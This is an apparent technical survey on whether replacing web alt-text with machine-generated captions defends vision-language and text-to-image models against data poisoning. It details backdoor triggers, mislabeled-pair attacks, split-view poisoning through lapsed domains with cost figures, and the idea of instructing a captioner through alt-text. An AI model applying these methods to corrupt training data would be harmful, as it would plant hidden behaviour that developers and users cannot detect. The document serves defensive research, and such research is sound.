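# Replacing Web Captions with Generated Ones as a Defense Against Data Poisoning

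## Image-caption pairs and how attackers corrupt them

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. Models that connect images with language are an inviting target because they learn from hundreds of millions of images that developers collect from the open web, along with the accompanying text. Anyone who can publish a web page can post an image with a false description, and a crawler may collect both. Many developers now discard some or all of the web text and have a vision-language model, the captioner, write new captions from the images. Whether this step, known as recaptioning, also works as a defense depends on which part of the image-caption pair an attack relies on.

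### How image-caption pairs train a model

The web text is mostly alt-text, an HTML attribute that browsers show when they cannot load an image and that screen readers read aloud to blind users. To build *LAION-5B*, then the largest public collection of image-text pairs, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) took image tags with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, then used an existing model to score how well each text fitted its image and removed every pair below a threshold. That last step cut about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, far too many to check by hand. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still lists mismatched text, boilerplate and spam among the usual faults of raw web pairs, and automatic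 filtering as the usual remedy.

The scoring model was CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million web pairs. CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, a representation. At each training step the model receives a batch of N pairs. Any image could in principle go with any caption, which makes N² possible pairings, and training raises the similarity of the N pairings that occur in the data while lowering the similarity of the other N² − N. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

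$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle x_j,\,t_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\langle x_j,\,t_k\rangle/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle x_k,\,t_k\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\langle x_j,\,t_k\rangle/\tau}}$$

where *x* and *t* are the representations of images and captions, the angle brackets measure similarity, and τ is a scaling factor that the model learns. The left-hand sum is small when each image resembles its own caption more than it resembles the other captions in the batch. The right-hand sum does the same job for captions.

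This formula doesn't measure whether a caption is correct, because "its own caption" means whatever text arrived with the image. If a photo of a cat arrives with the words "a basketball on a court", the loss falls when the photo's representation moves toward captions about basketball and away from captions about cats. To classify an image with the trained model, a user writes one sentence per class ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a basketball") and picks the class whose sentence has the representation closest to the image's. If training has moved the image's representation closer to the sentence for another class, the image gets the wrong label.

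Text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written prompt, learn differently but depend on the caption just as much. In the design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, an encoder compresses the image to a smaller array *z*, the training code adds random noise ε to it, and a network learns to predict that noise with the caption's help:

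$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, c(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here *z_t* is the noisy array at noise level *t*, and *c(y)* is the encoded caption. To generate an image, the network starts from noise and removes it step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. If many captions containing "dog" are paired with photos of cats, associating the word "dog" with cats improves the network's noise predictions, so it learns to generate cats when users ask for dogs.

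Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested this crude version as a baseline in *Nightshade*, a paper better known for a stealthier attack that alters the images. They found that 500 to 1,000 mismatched pairs were enough, and they attribute the small number to what they call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a training set of 600 million pairs, more than 92% of the nouns they counted each appear with fewer than 0.04% of the images. The attacker therefore has to outweigh only the clean examples of one concept and closely related concepts.

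### What an attacker controls, and some terms

An attacker who publishes web pages can control an image's pixels, its caption, and which image-caption pairs to publish and how many, but cannot change the training procedure. Attacks vary considerably in which of these controls they rely on.

Attackers can corrupt a model just by pairing existing images with the wrong existing captions. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) attached captions about sheep to unaltered photos of aeroplanes and added 125 such pairs, 0.08% of the data, while fine-tuning a CLIP model. Afterwards, 94% of unseen sheep captions returned an aeroplane among the top ten search results, compared with 20% for captions picked at random. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) selected and rewrote captions so that even the background details suited the false class,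 and reached success rates of up to 95.83%. The same method can also plant triggers made of words.

Five terms recur in this literature. *Poisoning* is the general name for planting harmful examples in training data. For example, an attacker might plant twenty copies of one cat photo with captions about basketball, so that the trained model calls that photo a basketball. A *backdoor* is planted misbehavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the *trigger*. A model might label cat photos correctly unless they have a small checkerboard in the corner, in which case it labels them as basketballs. A *dirty-label* poison is a pair whose caption does not describe its image, such as a cat photo captioned "a basketball". In a *clean-label* poison, the caption is true and the harmful signal is in the image, such as a checkerboard pasted onto a photo of a real basketball.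 After training on enough of these pairs, the model may associate the checkerboard with the word "basketball".

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) compared false-caption and clean-label attacks in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. Both attacks used a patch meant to make the model label images as bananas, and the success rate was the share of patched test images that it labelled that way. With false captions, poisoning 0.01% of the training pairs gave 100% success on a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, an older convolutional design. For the clean-label attack, they pasted the patch only onto images whose captions already mentioned bananas. Poisoning 0.07% of the pairs this way gave 95% success on the ResNet-50 model, but only 19% on a model with a ViT-B-16 encoder, a transformer. Truthful captions therefore made the attack harder in these tests but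 did not prevent it.

A backdoor can form without an attacker if a dataset repeats one visual element beside the same text often enough. In Conceptual Captions, a popular dataset of about 3 million image-caption pairs from the web, Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They suspected that models had learned the picture as a trigger, so they reconstructed a trigger pattern from each of two trained models. When pasted onto ordinary test images, the patterns worked 92% of the time on the researchers' own model and 99% of the time on a public model that others had trained on a larger, related dataset.

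### The 2021 attacks on CLIP

Earlier poisoning research mostly dealt with classifiers trained on curated, labelled datasets, so researchers had to explain at length how a bad example would get past the people who reviewed the data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) observed that this obstacle doesn't exist for CLIP, because no person reviews the image-caption pairs. They claimed no new technique, but they measured how little poisoned data an attack needs, and nearly all later work on the subject starts from their two attacks.

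The simpler attack makes the model misclassify one particular image. The attacker picks the image *x′* and a false label, say "basketball", collects a set of captions about that label, and pairs the same image with each of them:

$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in \text{caption set}\}$$

The attacker can find captions by searching the training data for the word "basketball". Some of the results don't fit, such as a caption about a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but most do, and the attack works despite the rest. Alternatively, the attacker can use the 80 sentence templates that CLIP uses to classify images. Developers remove duplicate images, but adding a little random noise to the pixels gets the copies past an exact-match check, and Carlini and Terzis say that the noise does not weaken the attack.

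Attackers pair an image with many different captions so that training moves the image's representation rather than the text's. When an image and a caption disagree, training can bring their representations together by moving either one. With a single caption, moving either would reduce the loss. But when a cat photo is paired with many different captions about basketball, moving the photo toward the captions is easier than moving all the captions toward the photo.

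Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions made the model assign the chosen image to the chosen class, out of 1,000 classes, in 40% of trials. Fifteen poisoned pairs in a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photos, succeeded in 20% of trials. In both cases, the poisoned pairs made up 0.0001% of the data. A comparable attack on semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on both labelled and unlabelled images, had needed to poison a share a thousand times as large. The poisoned models' accuracy on ordinary images did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so a developer running the usual tests would not have noticed the attack.

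CLIP is much easier to poison than an ordinary classifier. One reason, according to Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) in *Better Safe than Sorry*, is that a single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough, whereas a supervised classifier has to train on its poisoned examples for several rounds. Their defense, SafeCLIP, therefore tries to keep suspect pairs out of the joint loss from the start, and in their tests it cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to zero. Yao and colleagues report that their rewritten captions still get past SafeCLIP.

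Carlini and Terzis's other attack, the target-caption backdoor, pairs images that carry a visual trigger with captions naming the attacker's target class. It differs from the targeted attack, which repeats a single image, only in that it pastes the same patch onto a different image for each poisoned pair, so the patch is the only thing the poisoned images share. The patch was a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard that covered less than 1% of each 224-by-224 image. With 300 poisoned pairs out of 3 million, or 0.01%, the attack succeeded half the time. In a model with this backdoor, the patch largely outweighed the rest of the image, so two patched images had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two unrelated photos.

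Huang and colleagues got 100% with the same share of poison on the same type of encoder. The gap is most likely due to the captions, though neither team tested this. Carlini and Terzis took the backdoor's captions from the training data, while Huang and colleagues used fixed templates such as "a photo of a banana", which match the sentences used in the classification test. If so, the exact wording of a false caption greatly affects how well an attack works.

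Carlini and Terzis also tested how patch size, patch placement and model size affect the attack. Patches of 2 by 2 pixels had no effect, but patches of 4 by 4 already worked to some degree. With fewer than about 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked better when the patch was always in the same corner. Above that number, random placement made the attack much stronger, and it then worked wherever the patch appeared at test time. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never succeeded on a model with 1 million parameters and always succeeded on one with 30 million.

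Their most consequential finding was that with 300 poisons, the strength of the backdoor stayed nearly constant as the training set grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. They measured strength here by how similar patched images became, which takes far less computation than counting misclassifications. With 75 poisons, the effect held up to about a million pairs and then weakened. If the number of poisons matters more than their share, collecting more data is no protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) later found the same pattern in language models, where 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

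The targeted attack fits this pattern less well. Fifteen poisons in 15 million pairs were half as effective as three in 3 million, so the larger dataset did weaken the attack, unless the difference came from the kind of data. Even in 2021, 3 million pairs was a small training set. These experiments showed that the attacks worked at laboratory scale, but not whether they would work on hundreds of millions of pairs.

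### Buying the image behind a caption

They also assumed that the poisoned pairs would end up in the training set, which an attacker can't ensure just by publishing a page and waiting for a crawler. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a way to ensure it by exploiting the form in which these datasets are distributed.

LAION-5B is a table of image addresses and captions, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images themselves. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that the same is true of DataComp CommonPool, a newer collection of 12.8 billion pairs. Developers get whatever is at each address on the day they download it, which may be years after the maintainers made the table. In the meantime, some domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and replace the images. Carlini and colleagues call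 this attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different images at the same address.

The attacker cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the published table. Instead, the attacker searches the table for captions that already suit the attack, finds which of them belong to images on lapsed domains, buys those domains, and serves different pictures. This produces a dirty-label poison without the attacker writing any text. The replacement images also avoid LAION-5B's similarity filter, which scored the original images against their captions, unless the developer runs such a filter again after downloading.

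The cost is low. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier collection of about 400 million pairs, for $60 a year. On the day COYO-700M, another large dataset, was released, an attacker could already have controlled 0.1% of its images by buying domains worth less than $1,000, because collecting the data had taken nearly a year and some of the first domains had lapsed by the end. Carlini and colleagues bought several domains for each of ten datasets, logged the incoming requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

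The researchers tested the attack without affecting anyone else by swapping images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it. They chose ten object classes whose names each appeared in at least 1,000 captions on domains that could be bought cheaply. For each class, such as "apple", they took 1,000 pairs with that word in the caption and replaced all the images with one unrelated picture. These pairs made up only 0.00025% of the data per class, but the trained model classified the unrelated picture as the target object for six of the ten classes. In a variant, they paired harmless pictures with captions that the dataset's own metadata marked as unsafe. The safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, relies on CLIP representations. With the poisoned model, it would have flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as not safe for work.

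The 60% success rate comes from only ten targets in one trained model, so it could easily have been 40% or 80%. Still, the test shows that the attack can work at a larger scale. It succeeded more often than not, even though the training set was more than 100 times as large as Conceptual Captions and the attacker could not control the wording of the captions.

A simple defense is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of each original image, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit changes, and for the downloader to discard any file that does not match. The maintainers of six datasets added such hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. This defense also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched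 their hashes. Hashes that tolerate small changes do not help much, because an attacker can craft a different image that still matches. Carlini and colleagues also searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for domains that had changed both owner and content, and found no sign that anyone had tried this attack. The one suspicious case was a domain speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement.

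Hashes protect against images swapped after the maintainer recorded the hash, but not against pairs that were bad from the start. Recaptioning replaces the text in both cases. The captioner describes the image that was downloaded, and the caption the attacker wrote or selected is dropped from the training data. The attacker still controls the pixels, how many images to plant, and where to plant them.

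## How recaptioning works and how much web text each version keeps

Recaptioning removes an attacker's words only if the developer stops using the original alt-text, and many developers keep it in some form. Some choose at random between the alt-text and the new caption each time an image is used in training. Others show the alt-text to the captioner as a hint, or use the new caption only to decide whether the alt-text is good enough to keep. These methods differ greatly in how much of a false caption they let into training.

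### From image to new caption

Developers first clean the downloaded images. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes this process for a text-to-image model trained on about 700 million images. Its developers dropped files that would not decode, nearly blank pictures, and images with heavy watermarks, blur or unsafe content. They then removed exact copies, typically 3 to 5% of the records, and about 8% more that matched under a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that hardly changes when an image changes slightly. Removing duplicates can weaken a poisoning attack before captioning begins. A perceptual hash would probably match the slightly noisy copies in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, so the developer would keep only one.

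Next, the developer gives each remaining image to the captioner with an instruction. A typical one, from *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026), begins "You are an ai captioning assistant, please describe this image in detail" and then forbids the captioner from inventing anything. The captioner in that paper, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received only the image and the instruction.

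Inside a captioner, an image encoder turns the picture *x* into a representation *F(x)*, and a language model writes the caption *c* one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The captioner that Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, built for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 works this way, with CLIP as the image encoder. The probability of a caption is

$$P(c \mid x) = \prod_{j} P\big(c_j \mid c_1,\dots,c_{j-1},\,F(x)\big)$$

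This formula doesn't include the alt-text. If a cat photo has the alt-text "a basketball on a court", the captioner generates its caption from the photo alone.

Developers now usually generate several captions per image, which the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls the dominant pattern in industry. Detailed captions teach a text-to-image model more, but users tend to type short prompts, so the model needs training on both. LongCat-Image, one of the survey's examples, has captions at four levels of detail and uses the most detailed one 65% of the time. As long as every caption comes from the image alone, generating more of them doesn't change how much web text enters the training data.

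Words printed in an image can still reach its caption. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) first ran a text-recognition model over each image, then gave the recognised words to the captioner along with the image, so that the trained model would learn to draw legible text. Anyone who can publish an image with words printed on it can therefore get those words into a caption, although the words really are in the image.

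After captioning, developers commonly filter the data again by computing the CLIP similarity between each image and its new caption and discarding pairs that score below about 0.2, according to *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025). For Nvidia's SANA, several captioners each write a candidate caption for an image, and the training code picks one at random, favoring those with higher CLIP similarity.

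Finally, the developer pairs the surviving caption with the original image. Recaptioning doesn't change the pixels, so a small patch or an invisible alteration goes into training exactly as the attacker made it. Some developers have also become less strict about which images they keep. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) recommends keeping images with watermarks, blurred faces or compression damage and mentioning these flaws in the captions. Apart from checks already applied to the source datasets, the only filters removed duplicates and AI-generated images, reducing about 5 billion images to 3 billion.

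### Adopted for quality, and now nearly universal

Betker and colleagues adopted recaptioning because image generators kept ignoring parts of the user's prompt, a problem they traced to the training captions. Alt-text tends to name the main subject but omit the background, colors, and number and positions of objects, and often it has little to do with the picture. Their examples include a photo of a bathtub with the alt-text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" and a jar of rhubarb with the alt-text "23 (19 of 30) 1200". Models trained mostly on detailed synthetic captions produced images that matched their prompts better. Protection against false captions was a side effect, which helps explain why developers who saw some value in the old captions felt free to keep them.

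Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 well-known text-to-image models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 to SANA in late 2024. They found no usable documentation of the training data for SDXL, Lumina-T2X or FLUX. Of the other ten, the two oldest used web captions, and all eight from DALL-E 3 onward used a captioner. OpenAI and Google had their own captioners, while the other developers used publicly available ones.

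Model reports from 2026 also describe recaptioning. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) recaptioned every curated image, describing the original metadata as inadequate for teaching fine visual detail. MOSS-Image used Google's Gemma 4 as its captioner, and JoyAI-Image used Qwen3-VL-8B. *InternVL-U* (2026) used Qwen2.5-VL, the same model family used in the *Steering Visual Generation* pipeline. An error in one popular captioner could therefore spread to many models.

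The survey counts any model that uses a captioner, even if the model still trains on alt-text. Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary false-caption attacks fail in modern pipelines because the captioner overwrites the false caption. This is true when generated captions replace all the originals, but their list includes DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3, which were both trained partly on the original captions.

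### Mixing new captions with old ones

DALL-E 3 was trained on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones. Betker and colleagues kept the 5% because generated captions have patterns that are hard to notice, such as always ending with a period or starting with "a", and an image generator trained only on such captions might work badly with prompts that lack those patterns. They compared blends with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% synthetic captions, but did not include 100% in this comparison. They dropped the 65% blend midway because it did so badly, and among the rest, more synthetic captions always gave better results.

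Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on an even split of original and synthetic captions. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced the model, gives a different reason for keeping web text: a model trained on synthetic captions might forget concepts that the captioner doesn't know. The even split raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether generated images contain what the prompt asked for, from 43.3% to 49.8%. The gain came mainly from placing objects correctly and giving each object the right color, while the score for drawing a single object in a given color fell slightly. The paper compared the even split only with training entirely on original captions, so the result doesn't show that keeping half the web text is better than keeping a tenth or none. Two years later, MOSS-Image used the original caption 20% of the time.

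For CLIP models, the larger share can be the original web text. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a new version of Meta's CLIP in *Altogether* and got their best classification results with about 15% synthetic captions and 85% alt-text. This matters because most of the published false-caption attacks target CLIP. A developer who follows that recipe recaptions every image but still trains mostly on alt-text.

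How much protection does mixing give? Suppose an attacker plants *N* false captions, the developer trains for *E* epochs (complete passes over the data), and each time an image comes up, the training code uses the web caption with probability *q*. Then

$$\text{expected exposures} = N E q, \qquad P(\text{a given false caption appears at least once}) = 1-(1-q)^E$$

Carlini and Terzis's backdoor had a 50% success rate with 300 false captions. Over 32 epochs without recaptioning, a model would see those captions 300 × 32 = 9,600 times. If it used the original captions 5% of the time, as DALL-E 3 did, it would see them about 480 times. But each false caption would have a 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, chance of appearing at least once, so around 242 of the 300 would still get into training, most of them only once or a few times.

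If the developer instead chooses each image's caption once, before training, about 15 of the 300 false captions survive, and the model trains on each one 32 times. The total is again 480, but it comes from 15 images instead of 242. This should make a backdoor weaker, since 15 images are more likely than 242 to share something besides the trigger. Betker and colleagues chose again at each draw, so the figure of 242 applies to their method.

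The table repeats the calculation for the other proportions, using the same 300 captions and 32 epochs in every row so that the rows are comparable. It doesn't show how long any of these models actually trained.

| Chance of using the web caption | Where developers used it | Expected exposures to false captions | Chance that a given one appears | Left after a one-time choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
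| 5% | DALL-E 3 | 480 | 81% | 15 |
| 20% | MOSS-Image | 1,920 | 99.9% | 60 |
| 50% | Stable Diffusion 3 | 4,800 | almost 100% | 150 |
| 85% | Meta's CLIP | 8,160 | almost 100% | 255 |
| 100% | no recaptioning | 9,600 | 100% | 300 |

Shorter training narrows the gap between the two ways of choosing. After five epochs at 5%, a given false caption has had only a 23% chance of appearing, and with a single epoch the two methods are equivalent.

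These figures are only arithmetic and don't show whether an attack would succeed. Mixing may weaken some attacks more than the exposure count suggests. In a CLIP backdoor, the patched images that appear 480 times with false captions also appear 9,120 times with new ones. If the captioner describes those images correctly, the model trains on 19 accurate captions for every false one that links the patch to "basketball". Planting more poison doesn't change this ratio. At Stable Diffusion 3's proportion the ratio is one to one, and with 85% web text the false captions outnumber the true ones by more than five to one.

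Text-to-image models are probably less well protected. If an attacker pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats and the captioner correctly relabels some of them, the relabelled pairs teach the model about cats and do little to correct what it has learned about dogs. The attacker can then compensate by adding more pairs. Shan and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 mismatched pairs, so if 5% of pairs keep their web captions, an attacker would need 10,000 to 20,000. The $60 a year that Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated for LAION-400M would have bought control of about 40,000 pictures. Finding enough pictures with suitable captions on lapsed domains would be harder, but an attacker who publishes new pages can write the captions.

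Mixed pipelines can also keep more web text than the stated proportion. In MOSS-Image's pipeline, the 20:80 split applies only when an image has both kinds of caption. If one is missing, the training code uses the other, so an image that the captioner failed to describe would appear with its web caption every time.

### Captioners that read the alt-text

A captioner that sees only pixels may write "a lizard on a branch" where the person who posted the photo wrote "common iguana". Xu and colleagues start from the idea that this person is probably the best available expert on what the picture shows. They therefore give the captioner the alt-text as well, which changes the formula to

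$$P(c \mid x, a) = \prod_{j} P\big(c_j \mid c_1,\dots,c_{j-1},\,F(x),\,a\big)$$

where *a* is up to 128 tokens of alt-text. To train the captioner, they had human annotators revise the alt-text of about 23,000 images in two rounds, adding what was missing and deleting what wasn't in the picture. The captioner thus learned to correct alt-text as well as to expand it.

The captioner corrects some errors in the alt-text. Given a photo of a mushroom and the alt-text "a cat", it described a mushroom. Given an owl and "a bird and a dog", it left out the dog. But it also accepted specific names that it would not have chosen from the image alone. Without any alt-text, it called the owl a northern saw-whet owl, but with the alt-text "great gray owl, Strix nebulosa", it called the same bird a great gray owl. It did the same with a mushroom, a shell and a monkey. In all four cases the name in the alt-text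 was right, and accepting it made the caption better.

These examples don't include a name that is wrong but plausible, such as the wrong species of owl, which is what an attacker would supply. Judging by how the captioner behaves, it would probably reject a cat labelled as a basketball but might well accept one mushroom labelled as another. If so, rewriting stops crude mislabeling but still allows attacks that swap similar things, and confusing an edible mushroom with a poisonous one could do real harm.

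Xu and colleagues also ran a broader test that resembles careless poisoning. For 500 images with human-written reference captions, they gave the captioner alt-text from randomly chosen other images. The resulting captions had a CLIP score, which measures how well a caption fits its image, of 29.4, compared with 32.4 without alt-text and 33.3 with the correct alt-text. The original alt-text scored about the same, at 29.3. Overlap with the nouns and noun phrases in the human captions fell only slightly, from 19.2 without alt-text to 18.7. Most of the irrelevant text seems not to have affected the captions, but some of it did.

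*VeCLIP* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) split recaptioning between two models. The captioner LLaVA described the image in fewer than 20 words without seeing the alt-text, to limit its influence at this stage. Then Vicuna, a text-only language model, merged that description with the alt-text into one sentence. The merged caption can preserve details that the image doesn't show. For a photo of a house with the alt-text "112 Lafayette Dr.", it mentions the white roof and the porch, which LLaVA could see, and the address, which appeared only in the alt-text.

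This arrangement is less secure than Xu and colleagues' captioner because the model that merges the captions has no access to the image. If LLaVA describes a cat and the alt-text describes a basketball, Vicuna can't tell which is true, and a sentence about a cat with a basketball would satisfy its instructions. Xu and colleagues make the same criticism on grounds of accuracy. The one accidental safeguard is that Vicuna may refuse to process alt-text that is violent or describes something illegal, in which case the pipeline uses LLaVA's description alone. During training, Lai and colleagues use merged captions and raw alt-text equally often, so a false caption gets through unchanged half the time and may affect the merged caption the other half.

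Other developers put the web text directly into the captioner's instruction. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) generated a billion captions by giving the captioner each web page's title and the image's alt-text as a guide. The instruction tells the captioner to use any brand name that appears in the alt-text. It also says not to make things up, but a captioner that follows the brand rule will repeat a false brand name whenever the picture gives no clue to the real one. An attacker who controls the page also controls its title. The attacker could write the title or alt-text as a command to the captioner, a trick that works on many language models, but whether it would work here is a guess.

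Researchers have continued the practice with stronger captioners. For *TIPSv2* (2026), an image encoder trained partly with CLIP's loss, they had Google's Gemini Flash write captions from the image, its alt-text and a caption from a smaller model. A better captioner should more easily detect when the alt-text contradicts the picture. But it can't check names or places that can't be identified from the picture, and developers include the alt-text to supply these details.

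### Using new captions only to judge the old ones

Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues, in *Sieve*, use a captioner without training on anything it writes. For each image *x*, the captioner BLIP writes several captions *c₁, c₂* and so on. The code strips phrases such as "a photo of", and a small language model *S* converts each caption and the alt-text *a* into representations that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. The score is the similarity between the alt-text and the closest of the new captions:

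$$s(x,a) = \max_j \,\langle S(c_j),\,S(a)\rangle$$

Sieve keeps pairs with high scores, leaving their alt-text unaltered, and discards the rest. In one example, the alt-text of a photo of a living room was "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand". A CLIP-based filter gave this pair a fairly good score of 0.30, while Sieve gave it 0.12 because the captioner mentioned only a large window and a couch. From collections of 128 million and 1.28 billion pairs, Sieve kept the 20% with the highest average of its own score and the CLIP score. CLIP models trained on these subsets did better across 38 tasks than models trained on data selected by CLIP score alone, by 2.6% for the smaller collection and 1.7% for the larger.

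A cat photo with a caption about basketball should score badly under this method, since none of BLIP's captions for it would mention basketball. Crude false captions would disappear along with their images, which removes the poison more thoroughly than mixing does. But any poisoned captions that remain keep the attacker's exact words. A mostly accurate caption with one false detail or an added code word could score well and stay in. These are inferences, because Mahmoud and colleagues designed and tested the method for data quality. Averaging may also weaken the filter, since a high CLIP score can offset a low Sieve score.

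Nucleus-Image's developers computed a CLIP-based score for each image and its web text, then used the score to decide how much of the text to keep. Above 0.65, they kept the text as it was. Between 0.30 and 0.65, the captioner wrote an improved caption using both the image and the web text, and the original stayed in the data as a separate option. Below 0.30, the captioner wrote a new caption from the image and some information about its source. This approach is sensible for quality, because the captions that fit worst most need replacing. It also deals with the simplest form of split-view poisoning, in which an attacker puts an unrelated picture at the old address. Because scoring happens after the download, the new picture should score below 0.30 and lose its old caption. But if an attacker can raise the score above 0.65, the pipeline keeps the false caption unchanged.

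### The price of dropping web text altogether

Only full replacement with a captioner that sees just the image keeps the attacker's written text entirely out of the training captions. Whether this is practical for a developer depends mostly on what the model is for.

For text-to-image models, removing web text entirely seems to reduce quality only slightly. Xu and colleagues trained generators on 12 million images and measured how well the results matched detailed prompts. A model trained on alt-text scored 28.0. Training on 95% synthetic captions raised the score to 29.3 when the captioner saw only the image, and to 29.8 when it also read the alt-text. Going from 95% to 100% made no difference, so they called the 5% of web captions in DALL-E 3's training mix unnecessary. But their 100% result comes from the captioner that reads alt-text, so it doesn't represent a pipeline free of web text.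 The closest evidence for such a pipeline is the half-point difference between the two captioners at 95%, a modest loss compared with the gain from recaptioning.

CLIP models lose much more when synthetic captions replace all the alt-text. Lai and colleagues kept alt-text in half of the training draws because they expected a language model's uniform style to make the captions less varied. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which this lack of variety limited the benefit of synthetic captions as datasets grew. Xu and colleagues measured the loss by captioning 5 billion images and training otherwise identical CLIP models on different captions. Average accuracy over 26 classification tasks was 59.3% with alt-text alone. It fell to 53.8% with only synthetic captions from the captioner that reads alt-text, and to 44.5% when the captioner saw only the image. The mixture with 15% synthetic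 captions reached 60.4%.

The losses were largest on tasks that depend on specific names. Without any web text, accuracy dropped from 66.5% to 14.8% at telling bird species apart and from 27.9% to 4.9% at identifying aircraft models. On CIFAR-10, which has ten broad categories such as "dog" and "truck", it fell only from 93.1% to 88.6%. CLIP can't learn about species from a caption like "a small brown bird". The details it gets from alt-text are mostly ones the captioner could not have supplied, and removing them removes accurate names along with any false ones an attacker added.

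Xu and colleagues used a small captioner, with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, and they suspect its size was part of the problem. Current captioners know many more species and aircraft, so the gap is probably smaller now, though it's unclear by how much. Better descriptions also don't always make better training data for CLIP. *TIPSv2* reports that detailed Gemini captions did worse on their own than hoped. A very detailed caption is too easy to match with its image, so CLIP learns less from it. Switching at random between the detailed captions and simpler ones gave better results.

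Money is less of an obstacle. Wu and colleagues give prices of $0.60 per 1,000 captions for Microsoft's commercial service and $1.50 for Google's. At those rates, captioning a billion images once costs $600,000 or $1.5 million, and giving each image three captions of different lengths costs $1.8 million or $4.5 million. Developers who run an open captioner on their own hardware may pay much less. Nucleus-Image's developers report processing about 1,000 images per second on a group of Nvidia H100 servers. At that speed, a billion images would take around 12 days if captioning could keep up with the rest of the pipeline. Xu and colleagues captioned their 5 billion images three times for a single set of experiments.

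## What full replacement removes: false captions and text triggers

A developer who accepts these drawbacks and replaces every caption removes the false ones without having to find them, which most defenses against poisoning can't do. Filters have to find false captions, so they fail when an attacker writes convincing ones. Full replacement throws away all the web text, true and false, so it doesn't matter how many false captions there are or how well the attacker wrote them.

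### The independence argument

Write *xᵢ* for an image, *aᵢ* for its alt-text and *G* for the captioner. The captioner usually picks its words partly at random, so let *rᵢ* stand for those random choices. The trained model θ is then

$$\theta = T\big((x_1,c_1),\dots,(x_n,c_n);\,s\big), \qquad c_i = G(x_i, r_i)$$

where *T* is the training procedure and *s* is its own randomness, such as the order of the data. The alt-text doesn't appear anywhere on the right-hand side. As long as *r* and *s* have nothing to do with the alt-text, two datasets with the same images and completely different alt-text lead to the same model, or more exactly to the same probability distribution over models. In the notation of information theory,

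$$I(a;\,\theta \mid x) = 0$$

which means that, given the images, the alt-text and the trained model carry no information about each other. Anything the attacker put only in the alt-text is lost.

This result depends on the captioner never receiving the alt-text. If the captioner uses the alt-text as a hint, or the pipeline falls back on the web caption when captioning fails, the formula must include *a* again.

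Keeping the attacker's words out isn't enough, because the captioner must also describe the image correctly. If it mistakes a cat for a basketball, the model learns the falsehood the attacker wanted to plant. The captions needn't be very good, as long as their mistakes aren't the ones the attacker wants. "An animal on a couch" is a poor caption for a cat photo, but it's useless to an attacker who wanted "basketball". An attacker with access to the same captioner could look for ordinary photos that it gets wrong in a useful way and publish many of them, and the independence argument would not rule this out.

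The argument also does not account for alt-text's influence on which images enter the dataset. LAION-5B's maintainers kept only pairs whose text matched the image well enough, so an attacker can use suitable alt-text to get an image into the dataset, even if the developer later deletes the text. The attacker then controls only the image, because the captioner still writes the caption. Finally, the argument does not cover poisoning of the captioner itself. A captioner trained on poisoned web text could write false captions without seeing the image's original alt-text.

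### A mislabeled photo

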